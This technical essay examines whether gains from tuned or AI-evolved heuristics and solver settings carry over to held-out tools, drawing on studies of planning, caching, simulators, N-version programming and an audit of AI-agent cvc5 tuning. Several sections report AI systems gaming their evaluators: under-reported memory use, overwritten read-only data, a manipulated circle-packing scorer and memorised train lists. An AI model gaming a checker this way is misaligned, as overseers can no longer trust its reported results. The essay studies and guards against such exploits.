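Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, used this method to write heuristics that estimate how far a state is from the goal. They scored each candidate on 100 training problems from ten domains by how many it solved and how quickly. On 720 test problems from eight other domains, the best evolved heuristic solved 368, while the best of 19 existing heuristics solved 352.

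The heuristics were tested on held-out domains but not on a held-out planner. In the main experiments, every heuristic ran in the planner Scorpion with the same search method, which always explores the state that looks closest to the goal. Gestrin and Seipp chose this simple method to isolate the effect of the heuristic. Leading planners combine several heuristics, one of which may already provide the guidance a new heuristic would add.

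The lead of 16 problems is also probably somewhat too high, because the main experiment had 18 evolutionary runs and the researchers highlighted the heuristics that did best on the test set. Two other highlighted heuristics, also the best of their kind on the test set, solved 352 and 333 problems. The strongest existing heuristic was also chosen by its test score, which partly offsets the bias. Running only the best evolved heuristic and the strongest existing one on new problems would remove the bias.

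The code of the evolved heuristics suggests which gains might carry over to another planner. One heuristic calculates the same estimates as the established FF heuristic, but stops earlier and clears its working data faster. It solved 352 problems, while FF solved 350. A planner with a faster version of FF would gain little from these changes. The winning heuristic also clears its data faster, but it changes the estimate as well, adding a penalty when several actions in a simplified plan alter the same variable and another for goals not yet reached.

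A programmer could add the penalties, but not the faster clearing, to a second planner and count how many states it explores with and without them. Exploring fewer states with the penalties would support the heuristic as a general idea, even if calculating the penalties takes so long that the planner is no faster.

### Cache heuristics and a false memory report

A cache keeps recently used data in fast storage and has to evict something when it is full. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts to have the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write complete eviction heuristics for the cache simulator libCacheSim. The simulator requires each heuristic to report how many bytes per object it uses for its own records, so that these bytes can be counted against the cache's memory.

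All 50 heuristics that the model produced in the first attempt under-reported this figure. The evaluator credited them with gains of 3% to 5.1% over evicting the oldest object first. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the under-reporting.

A false report of memory use benefits a heuristic more when the cached objects are small. Suppose a cache has 1,000,000 bytes for objects of 100 bytes, and a heuristic keeps 40 bytes of records for each object but reports only 10. The simulator would fit 9,090 objects in the cache, at 110 bytes each, but a real cache would hold only 7,142. With objects of 20,000 bytes, the same false report would add only 0.15% to the cache's capacity. The average object is about that size or larger in several groups of traces from the collection the researchers used. The false reports may therefore explain little of the gain, unless the heuristics also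 kept long records of objects they had already evicted. Rerunning the simulator with correct figures would show how much of the gain they explain.

A second simulator would expose the problem only if it measured the records itself. If it also relied on what each heuristic reported, all 50 would pass again. A real cache would either exceed its memory limit or hold fewer objects and have a lower hit rate, whatever the heuristic reported.

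In the second attempt, the model worked as a coding agent that could read the simulator's source code and test its own programs. Its ten heuristics improved on the same baseline by 36.4% to 46.8%, and none under-reported its records. Several, including the best, overwrote data that the simulator's rules treat as read-only. The second-best tried to free the same memory twice when a program deleted an object by name, which can crash a real system. Many real applications routinely delete objects by name, but the evaluator never did, so it did not detect the bug.

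Dwivedula and colleagues responded by having the language model write less. In their system Vulcan, the model supplies only a function that scores each object, while fixed code stores the data and carries out the evictions. They divided 106 recorded workloads into ten groups and evolved one heuristic for each group, using a single workload from it. In three groups, the new heuristic performed better on average across the whole group than any of the 13 existing heuristics.

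These tests still ran in libCacheSim. Vulcan is meant to produce heuristics specialised to one workload and one type of hardware, so poor results on an unrelated cache would not show that it had failed. The relevant held-out test would use the real cache that the simulator represents. For a different task, moving data between fast and slow memory, the researchers scored candidates by running real programs on a server that emulated the slower memory, and found gains of 2.5% to 7.9%.

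### A second scorer

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, saw a more obvious exploit. They asked coding agents to write programs that place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Their best valid sum was about 2.636, but some programs manipulated the scorer and received more than 10¹⁰.

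Geometry alone rules out such a score. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, so

$$\pi \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2 \le 1 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$$

Where no AI reviewer screened the programs, the researchers discarded every score above 3, which no valid result can reach. But a program that reaches 2.70 by letting circles overlap slightly would pass this filter. A separately written scorer that takes only the positions and radii and checks every pair of circles for overlap would reject it. This scorer has to run where the agents can't change it.

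### Simulation optimisation bias

A simulator can be free of bugs and still give a tuned setting too high a score. Robot controllers, for instance, have to cope with friction, weights and delays that nobody knows exactly, so engineers tune them over a sample of simulated conditions. The best score on that sample is optimistic on average, just as a tuned solver's training score is. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the excess the simulation optimisation bias:

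$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \ge 0$$

Here θ is a setting, ξ is one simulated condition, J(θ, ξ) is the score (higher is better), and n is the number of conditions in the sample.

The bias can't be negative. The tuner picks the setting that scores highest on its sample, so that score is never below the truly best setting's score on the same sample. Averaged over many samples, the truly best setting's score equals its true value, so the picked setting's score averages at least that much.

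Suppose low and high friction are equally likely, and there are three settings to choose from.

| Setting | Low friction | High friction | True average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With one simulated condition, the tuner always picks A or B and reports a score of 10. The best true average is 6, so the bias is 4. With two conditions drawn at random, half the samples contain the same friction twice, and the tuner again reports 10. The other half contain both frictions, so the tuner picks C and reports 6. The reported score averages 8, and the bias falls to 2.

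Running the chosen setting on new conditions gives an unbiased estimate of its true performance. After tuning on one condition, that estimate averages 5. The drop from 10 to 5 consists of the bias of 4 and a loss of 1 from choosing A or B instead of C. After tuning on two conditions, the average drops from 8 to 5.5, with a bias of 2 and a loss of 0.5.

In practice, nobody knows that C is best, so Muratore and colleagues estimate the loss from the wrong choice, which they call the optimality gap. They draw fresh conditions, optimise again on those alone, and compare the new winner with the original candidate on the same conditions. The comparison favours the new winner because it was chosen for doing well on those conditions, so on average the difference is at least as large as the true gap. If the candidate is A and there are two fresh conditions, the new winner averages 8 and A averages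 5, which gives an estimated gap of 3, although the true gap is 1.

An estimate that errs in this direction is useful for safety. Muratore and colleagues repeat the comparison with several new winners and calculate a cautious upper limit for the gap. If the limit is still too high, they retrain on more conditions.

### A second simulator before the hardware

Varying the test conditions within one simulator can't reveal an error that the simulator makes under all conditions. If it always gives a robot's feet too much grip on the floor, a walking controller that depends on this grip will pass with any weight, delay or starting position. A second simulator that calculates contact differently may expose the problem before the controller is tried on a real robot.

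In *Humanoid-Gym*, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) follow this sequence for two-legged robots. They train controllers under varied simulated conditions in Nvidia's Isaac Gym, which can run thousands of simulated robots at once. They then run the controllers in MuJoCo, a slower simulator with a different physics engine, before transferring them without further training to two real robots, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall.

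The researchers had adjusted MuJoCo to match the real robot's movements more closely, so it was not fully independent of the target. The adjustment makes MuJoCo better at predicting what that robot will do, but success in MuJoCo is therefore weaker evidence about robots it has not been matched to.

A controller's failure in MuJoCo doesn't show which simulator is wrong. To find out, an engineer can have the real robot make one simple movement, such as swinging a leg, and compare the recorded joint angles with those from both simulators.

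## What a failed or passed transfer test shows

Engineers want to know whether a tuned gain is general, a specialisation or an exploit, but any of the three can pass or fail a transfer test. A general gain can fail because the held-out tool's default already includes it, and an exploit can pass because both tools have the same bug. As with a medical test, interpreting the result depends on how often each kind of gain passes and how common each kind is.

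### A worked example with invented rates

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer has 1,000 tuned configurations that beat the default on the tuning tool. Of these, 40% are general improvements, 40% are specialisations and 20% are exploits. On the held-out tool, 90% of the general improvements, 30% of the specialisations and 10% of the exploits pass.

| Kind of gain | Candidates | Pass | Fail | Share of passes | Share of failures |
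|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General improvement | 400 | 360 | 40 | 72% | 8% |
| Specialisation | 400 | 120 | 280 | 24% | 56% |
| Exploit | 200 | 20 | 180 | 4% | 36% |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 100% | 100% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result for the exploits among the passes:

$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.02}{0.50} = 0.04$$

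A pass cuts the probability of an exploit from 20% to 4%. A failure makes a general improvement unlikely but does little to distinguish specialisations from exploits: the ratio of specialisations to exploits is 2 to 1 before the test and about 1.6 to 1 among the failures. Discarding every failure loses 320 genuine gains (280 specialisations and 40 general improvements), but keeping them all for use on the tool they were tuned on also keeps 180 exploits.

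If the two tools share flaws that let half of the exploits pass, then 100 of the 580 passes are exploits. That is 17%, only slightly lower than the 20% before the test.

A second held-out tool helps only if its flaws differ from the first tool's. Suppose general improvements and specialisations pass it at the same rates as the first, and the two tools' results for these are independent. Then 324 of the 360 general improvements and 36 of the 120 specialisations would pass. If the second tool also has the flaws that let 100 exploits through, it would remove some genuine gains but no exploits, and the exploits would make up 22% of the remaining 460.

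Checking the answers first works better in this example. If a checker catches nine out of ten exploits before the transfer test, 20 remain. Even if half of those pass the test, exploits make up only 10 of the 490 passes, or 2%.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Before accepting a failure as real, the engineer should check that the difference exceeds the noise floor and that the settings took effect on the held-out tool. The test machine can also cause a false failure. Eggensperger and colleagues tested a faulty script that stopped waiting for a solver at the time limit but left the solver running. They started 16 tuning runs on each of five 16-core machines. After the planned two days, only one machine had finished. A day later, three of the others were still frozen and the fourth was unreachable. In a transfer test, a few leftover processes could make whichever configuration ran last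 look slow. Alternating runs of the default and the tuned configuration reduces this risk.

The next step is to check the answers on the tuning tool, starting with the instances that gained the most, and to time a few runs with a clock outside the measuring script. If the answers are wrong or some of the work was not timed, the gain is an exploit.

If the answers are right, removing the tuned changes one at a time can show which of them fails to transfer.

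| Options changed | Tuning tool | Held-out tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (default) | 100 s | 100 s |
| A, B and C | 50 s | 104 s |
| B and C | 63 s | 130 s |
| A and C | 80 s | 80 s |
| A and B | 50 s | 104 s |

Without B, the configuration takes 80 seconds on both tools, so A saves a fifth of the time on each. B speeds up the tuning tool but slows the held-out one, and C has no effect. The full configuration failed the test even though A's gain carried over completely. Removing one change at a time can miss two options that do the same job, because removing either has no effect while the other remains. Adding each change to the default by itself reveals such pairs.

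The engineer can then retune option B on the held-out tool. If another value gives a similar speed-up there, the option matters on both tools and only its best value differs, as with a memory limit that has to match the cache. If no value helps, the gain depends on something the held-out tool lacks, which could be a useful feature or a bug. Any revised configuration needs a final test on a tool that has not been used yet.

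Counting search steps narrows down the cause further. If the tuned configuration saves as many steps on the held-out tool but each step takes longer, the likely cause is the hardware or how the data is laid out in memory. The effect of file names on UBCSAT was an example. If the configuration saves steps only on the tuning tool, the cause is a difference in how the two programs search. The engineer can test either explanation by changing only the suspected cause, for example by running fewer solvers at once so that each has more cache.

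Finally, the engineer can ask whether the tool's designers would consider the source of the gain a feature or a defect. A setting that uses a large cache, which is a feature, will probably keep working on that machine. But a setting that avoids the message-passing problem in cvc5 will lose its value when the developers fix that defect. Thompson's evolved circuits relied on physical effects that no chip manufacturer promises to preserve. The engineer still has to check the answers, because an encoding can exploit even an intended feature. Solver designers include a feasibility tolerance on purpose, for example, but an encoding that uses it to ship a pallet from a closed warehouse is an exploit.

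| Test result | Finding | Likely kind of gain | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Answers checked, same cause at work on both tools | General improvement | Use it on the tools that the claim covers |
| Pass | Answers unchecked, or tools with shared code | Undecided | Check the answers, then test on an unrelated tool |
| Fail | Wrong answers or uncounted work | Exploit | Discard it and report the flaw |
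| Fail | Right answers, cause is a feature of the tuning tool | Specialisation | Keep it for that tool |
| Fail | Right answers, cause is a defect in the tuning tool | Specialisation to a defect | Use it for now and test again after each upgrade |
| Fail | Held-out default already includes the gain | General improvement | Keep the held-out tool's default |
| Fail | One change does harm, the others transfer | Mixed | Separate the changes and test the rest again |
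| Fail | Difference within the noise floor | Undecided | Run more seeds and instances |

### Why a pass can mislead

A tuned configuration can pass because the default is poor. Eggensperger and colleagues found cases in which a solver's default was worse than a configuration drawn at random. If the default is that poor and the pass rule only requires beating it, most configurations might pass. Running 20 random configurations on the held-out tool would test this. If 15 of them beat the default, the tuned configuration's pass is weak evidence that its tuning transferred.

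Shared flaws are harder to notice, and they can arise in several ways:

- Two solvers may share an ancestor, such as MiniSat, and inherit its bugs.
- Separately written solvers may call the same library, for instance to read the input file or to handle very large numbers.
- Both may work from the same mistaken specification, such as a faulty encoding.
- Both may run on the same unrepresentative instances. The GPU kernel that skipped a calculation needed only for negative numbers would pass on any GPU as long as all the test inputs were positive.

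### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Programs written by people who never met can still fail on the same inputs. The best-known evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested the assumption that programs fail independently in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs.

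Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a trusted 28th program.

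The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that at least two of the programs fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - p_j)$$

where the first product is the probability that none fails and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. The blog post Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that about 127 of the million inputs should have caused joint failures. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

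A comparison of two of the programs shows how strong the overlap could be. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use a simple formula for pairs. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, the expected number of joint failures is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_i F_j}{T}$$

One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect 0.3 joint failures, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that made the Virginia program fail. It could therefore have exposed those errors only by giving a different wrong output.

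About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also makes a line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson attributed both faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Two teams of solver developers could share such gaps.

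### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which is their own account of the dispute.

The critics said that students working without a strict development process had not really done N-version programming, and that such a process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any failure rate published for a UCLA experiment. They also said that nobody had shown in a controlled experiment that a stricter process reduces joint failures.

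The critics also cited their own experiment with programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. But two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Knight and Leveson add that the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

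Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails when there is no majority. When they repeated the vote separately for each output value, as another critic had suggested, the results did not change. Joseph's distinction matters for a transfer test because comparing two solvers' answers reveals an error if their wrong answers differ, but not if they match.

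According to Knight and Leveson, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a later NASA-led study of 20 programs, reached the same conclusion about independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it. The study is the best answer to the complaint about method because its development process was close to the one the critics recommended.

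In Knight and Leveson's experiment, using three versions of a program instead of one greatly reduced failures, but far less than if the versions had failed independently. Single programs failed on an average of 700 inputs per million, and groups of three failed on about 40. With independent failures at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on about 1 per million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

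### Programs written by AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The researchers gave the 1986 specification to 23 language models in five coding-agent systems and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. There were 429 joint failures on a million inputs, compared with an expected 115.

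Shape of Code counts the inputs on which two or more programs in the same language failed, and finds 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. If these counts come from the same 429 inputs, at least 416 inputs caused joint failures in all three languages. Rewriting a tool in another language would then be a weak way to get an independent check.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had improved the document after an earlier experiment, thought none of the common faults they found came from ambiguity. A clearer specification might prevent misreadings, but the difficult geometry would still be difficult.

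Voting also reduced the average number of failures here, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Nogueira and colleagues studied 224 short programming problems with twelve models and found a smaller benefit. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style. By analogy, a solver built by another team with a different method should be a better held-out tool than a translation of the same solver into another programming language.

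An engineer can use the formula for pairs to look for shared flaws before choosing a held-out tool. Suppose two solvers each run on 1,000 small instances with known answers, including many odd and extreme cases. One gives 50 wrong answers and the other 40. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 2 instances, with a standard deviation of 1.35. If both are wrong on 20, the solvers almost certainly have something in common. The test should count only wrong answers, not timeouts, because hard instances make unrelated solvers time out together. The formula also treats all tests as equally difficult, so Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

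### Verifiers misled by the same rounding

Programs that share no code or specification can still share a weakness, because nearly all of them use the same kind of rounded arithmetic. A neural-network verifier might try to prove that no small change to an image will alter the label a network gives it. Some verifiers are guaranteed to give a definite answer in every case, but the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.

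In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks for which rounding made the verifier MIPVerify certify something false. MIPVerify uses a separate integer-programming solver for its calculations. The researchers tried it with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK, and in almost every test the verdict was wrong with all three. Checking Gurobi's result with CPLEX would therefore rarely have revealed the error.

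They also ran preliminary tests on four other verifiers. Three wrongly certified at least some of the networks, though in one test, one of the three did so only after the network was slightly adjusted. The fourth, ReluVal, gave the right answer on the one type of network it could process. The tests covered few networks, and some of the wrong verdicts may have had other causes, such as bugs, so three out of four isn't a usable error rate. But the networks had been designed for MIPVerify, so the result shows that an input aimed at one tool can also cause wrong verdicts in others. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) similarly warns that verifiers may rely on solvers with heuristics that break soundness, the guarantee that whatever the verifier certifies is true.

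Zombori and colleagues could often expose the problem by making random changes to the network's parameters that were too small to affect how an ordinary network classifies images. A similar check could help diagnose a tuned configuration. The engineer could change each objective coefficient in an integer program by a random amount, about a billionth of its value, and rerun the default and tuned configurations. If the gain disappears, it probably depended on exact ties or on a particular pattern of rounding.

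### Measuring the error rates

None of the studies discussed so far tested known exploits and known genuine gains on held-out tools and counted both kinds of error. No measurements therefore support the worked example's pass rates of 90%, 30% and 10%, its starting shares, or its 50% pass rate for exploits when tools share flaws.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count of exploits. The researchers gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the direction, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a checker that only compared the directions. When the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answers again, the lists failed but the rule about red cars still worked. GPT-5-mini produced no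 such shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These counts can't provide the missing pass rate for exploits, because Helff and colleagues define a shortcut as an answer that passes the first check and fails the second. A rule that fits only by coincidence, such as one about colour when the real pattern concerns length, would pass both checks and not be counted.

A direct measurement needs exploits that researchers can identify without a transfer test. One way to get them is to adapt the method of Knight and Leveson, who wrote a correction for each of the 45 faults they found and could switch the corrections on selectively. Solver developers could make their fixes for past bugs, such as the one in Glucose, switchable in the same way. Researchers would put one bug back, tune until a configuration benefits from it, and confirm the exploit by checking that the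 gain disappears when the bug is removed. They would then run that configuration on the held-out tools. For comparison, they would need genuine gains with a known cause, such as a rule that saves search steps on every version or a memory limit that helps only with a large cache.

If 10 out of 100 known exploits passed, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would be roughly 5% to 18%. With the other numbers from the worked example, exploits would make up between 2% and 7% of all passes. The pass rate would apply only to similar pairs of tools, and it might be too low even for those. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch unique faults more easily than common ones. If they are right, the bugs still hidden in mature solvers are more likely to be shared than those developers have already found.

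## Auditing solver settings tuned by AI agents

Wang and colleagues published enough detail about their cvc5 campaign for an outsider to check much of it. The AI agents' 4,545 proposals led to tuned settings for 13 divisions, the problem categories of the annual SMT competition, SMT-COMP. The aim was to solve as many satisfiable problems as possible within 24 seconds each. The researchers never tested the tuned settings on another version of cvc5 or another solver, but their records show which gains would probably carry over.

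### How the agents worked

The agents tuned the cvc5 team's entry to the 2025 competition (version 1.3.0-modified). It has 494 adjustable options, and the final configurations change 78 of them. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, took turns for most of the campaign. Each agent started its turn with no memory of earlier ones, so it first read the saved records of past experiments, including the failures. It then proposed changes for one or more divisions.

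By the second phase, a fixed program ran each proposal on all the training problems in its group of divisions and passed every solution to Dolmen, a separate checker. The program kept a division's change only if Dolmen confirmed every solution and the number of solved problems rose. The agents could not edit this program, the training set or the time limit, and the rules barred them from looking at the test problems.

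The first 10,104 training problems came from the 2025 competition, and all had timed out at least once in a preliminary run. For the last phase, the researchers added 5,148 problems from 2026, a 30% sample of those remaining in each division.

### Results on unseen problems

On 12,498 unseen problems from 2026, the tuned configurations solved more than the official cvc5 entry in ten divisions, tied in two and did worse in one. On 51,671 unseen problems from 2025, they solved more in eight divisions, tied in three and did worse in two. The average gain, a geometric mean that gives every division equal weight, was 7.8% on the 2026 problems and 6.8% on the 2025 problems. The total number of solved problems rose by only 3.3% for 2026 and 2.3% for 2025.

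| Division, 2026 | Unseen problems | Official cvc5 | Tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | 919 | 481 | 640 |
| Equality with bit-vectors | 251 | 133 | 226 |
| Linear integer arithmetic | 1,004 | 754 | 826 |
| Arrays or datatypes with bit-vectors | 931 | 824 | 879 |
| Linear real arithmetic | 354 | 303 | 324 |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | 729 | 556 | 504 |
| Seven other divisions | 8,310 | 7,890 | 7,905 |

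More than half of the 7.8% average gain comes from equality with bit-vectors, a division with 2% of the problems. The average gain over the other twelve divisions is 3.8%.

The loss in nonlinear real arithmetic looks like over-tuning. In 2025, the tuned configuration solved more of this division's training problems than the official entry (131 against 117) but fewer of the unseen ones (1,654 against 1,883). Because the early training problems had all timed out before, tuning rarely included the easier problems that a change could stop the solver from solving. The 2026 training sample did include such problems, and the tuned configuration solved fewer of them all told than the official entry (116 against 132). But by then the measuring program compared each proposal only with the best configuration so far, so its results couldn't show that the original default was better.

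A slower machine probably doesn't explain this loss. According to SMT-COMP (2025), the official entry solved 2,017 nonlinear real problems with a limit of 1,200 seconds, only 17 more than in the first 24 seconds. A moderate difference in speed would therefore hardly change the count.

In nonlinear integer arithmetic, a large loss was also hidden by a larger gain. On the unseen 2026 problems, the number solved rose from 189 to 420 in the ITS collection but fell from 146 to 19 in the SAT14 collection. One technique, which repeatedly narrows the range of values each variable can take, probably explains much of the fall. In training, switching it off raised the number of SAT14 problems solved from 21 or 22 to 105 or 106 out of 110, but reduced the number of ITS problems solved by 88 to 99. SAT14 made up about 2% of the training problems in this division and 17% of the unseen ones, so keeping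 the technique gave a better training score. Someone whose problems resemble SAT14 would do better with the default settings.

### Crashes and wrong solutions

At first, the campaign counted any run that ended before the time limit as a success, even if cvc5 had crashed. In the second week, a human operator noticed this and changed the score to count actual answers. Dolmen's checks began only in the second phase, after about two weeks of tuning.

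From then on, the checks found wrong solutions in 6,661 runs across 111 measurements. The measuring program rejected every division that had one. Most of the wrong solutions involved a few options, such as one that changes how cvc5 handles datatypes, and Wang and colleagues suspect bugs in the solver. cvc5's developers also seem wary of combining options. According to the release notes in Debian's *NEWS.md*, they made the solver's "safe options" setting in version 1.1.2 reject any command that uses more than one regular option.

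Wang and colleagues removed three more options for correctness before the final evaluation. The final configurations gave no known wrong answers on the 78,844 problems in the two competition sets. Dolmen couldn't confirm 997 solutions, mostly because cvc5 had left some values of a function unspecified. The tuned counts exclude these solutions, while the official counts include every "satisfiable" answer, which puts the tuned configurations at a disadvantage in the comparison.

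Since a checker confirmed every solution counted for the tuned configurations, wrong answers can't explain the final gains, as they did with Glucose.

### Gains smaller than the noise

Of the 57 changes accepted in the last phase of the campaign, 46 improved the count by at most three problems, including 31 that improved it by exactly one. Repeated runs of identical floating-point configurations differed by up to four problems. Only one of the 57 changes passed a paired statistical test, and none did after Holm's correction for multiple tests.

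A gain of three problems is too small to pass McNemar's test. Even if the new configuration lost none of the problems its predecessor solved, the statistic would be 3² / 3 = 3, which gives a p-value of 0.08. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a small change is useless. But later measurements don't support the small changes either. Configurations that contained an accepted change outscored the change's original predecessor in only 25 of 56 cases, although other edits may have affected these results.

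One agent worked out what was happening in nonlinear integer arithmetic. It found ten runs of configurations equivalent to the current best one, with a mean of 3,386 solved problems and a standard deviation of about 5.4. The score to beat was 3,396, the highest of the ten. The expected maximum of ten normal values is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so luck alone would give a best score of about

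$$3{,}386 + 1.54 \times 5.4 \approx 3{,}394$$

The probability that at least one of ten such runs reaches 3,396 is 1 − Φ(1.85)¹⁰, or about 28%. The record is therefore no evidence that the configuration is better than its average of 3,386 suggests.

A lucky record also makes it harder for real improvements to beat it. If scores vary as they did in the ten runs, a configuration that solves five more problems on average has only a 15% chance of beating 3,396, and one that solves ten more has a 46% chance. A configuration that is no better still has a 3% chance, and each time one succeeds, the record rises again.

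The agent's discovery had no effect because only the human operators could change the acceptance rule. This restriction stops agents from making their own test easier, but it also requires someone to read their reports and act on them. Rerunning each of the 57 accepted configurations and its predecessor five times would have replaced many of the lucky scores with fair ones. This would have taken 570 measurements, compared with 2,865 proposals in that part of the campaign.

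The list of changed options also includes a random seed. A seed chosen by tuning probably did well by luck, as Eggensperger and colleagues found with Saps, so any new test should use a different seed.

Four single changes to the search each gained between 134 and 520 problems in one round, mostly early in the campaign. In nonlinear integer arithmetic, the difference between two runs of the same configuration has a standard deviation of about 5.4 × √2 = 7.6, so noise can't explain gains of several hundred.

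### A baseline from other machines

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues took the official cvc5 entry's results from the competition's records instead of running it, and counted the answers that had arrived within 24 seconds. Those runs used a different build and had a limit of 1,200 seconds, on different machines from the researchers' own, where the tuned configurations ran with a 24-second limit. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the settings and all these other differences.

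This matters most for narrow wins. In floating-point arithmetic, the tuned configuration solved 24,332 problems from the full 2025 set, 11 more than the best competitor. The set includes training problems, and a slightly faster machine could account for a lead that small.

Some of the larger gains also come from using more processors. In the SMT-COMP (2025) results for nonlinear integer arithmetic, the official entry's processor time and elapsed time were almost the same, at about 1.57 million seconds, so it was running essentially one strategy at a time. The tuned configuration runs five at once on four logical processors. During tuning, going from one strategy to four solved 255 more problems, and adding a fifth solved another 61. Running strategies in parallel helps someone who is waiting for a single answer, but a company that already keeps every processor busy with other problems may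 gain little.

Running both configurations on the same machine with the same build would remove these doubts. If the solver's code has changed, the comparison also needs a base build, which Xie, Xu and Zhang (2026) publish alongside their own in *cvc5-xyz (smt comp 2026)*.

### What caused the gains

The agents' explanations do not reliably identify what caused the gains. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract 964 hypotheses from the agents' notes, 901 of them written before the measurement they concerned. Measurements supported 96 and contradicted 113, and most of the rest were inconclusive or untested. These counts are rough, because a second AI reader often disagreed about the direction of change an agent had predicted. The researchers' own experiments and source-code analysis provide clearer evidence and suggest four causes.

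For nonlinear integer problems, cvc5's default schedule is designed for 1,200 seconds, so its first strategy can use up all of a 24-second limit. On 20 hand-picked problems, the default schedule solved 1, a shortened schedule solved 8, and running five strategies in parallel solved 12. The tuned configuration solved all 20.

The official records support this explanation on a much larger set. With 1,200 seconds, the official entry solved 6,221 of the 7,516 nonlinear integer problems from 2025, but only 2,940 of them in the first 24 seconds. The total solving time implies that the other 3,281 took between 458 and 479 seconds each on average. We would expect roughly this average if the default often finds the answer soon after its first strategy's 420 seconds run out. The tuned configuration solved 5,034 problems within 24 seconds, so much of its gain probably came from starting cvc5's existing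 strategies sooner.

For linear integer problems, one of cvc5's default strategies uses an option that doesn't work when the solver has to produce a solution, so cvc5 falls back on something else. On 20 selected linear problems, the default solved 5, the intended strategy run alone without the conflicting option solved 9, and the tuned configuration solved 12. The researchers had picked these problems from an earlier run in which the tuned configuration solved all 20, and choosing problems by their success in one run favoured lucky results. The machines were also busy during the experiment.

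**A blocked output pipe.** Only the tuned configuration solved the 94 problems mentioned earlier from equality with bit-vectors. On 79 of them, the default probably failed because its worker process got stuck while sending a long solution. Each of the 79 produced more than 64 KB of output, and none of the 132 problems that both configurations solved produced that much. In linear real arithmetic, 14 of the 21 problems that only the tuned configuration solved also had long outputs. A direct test would be to run the default on these 93 problems with cvc5 still building solutions but not printing them, and quick answers would confirm that the pipe is the cause.

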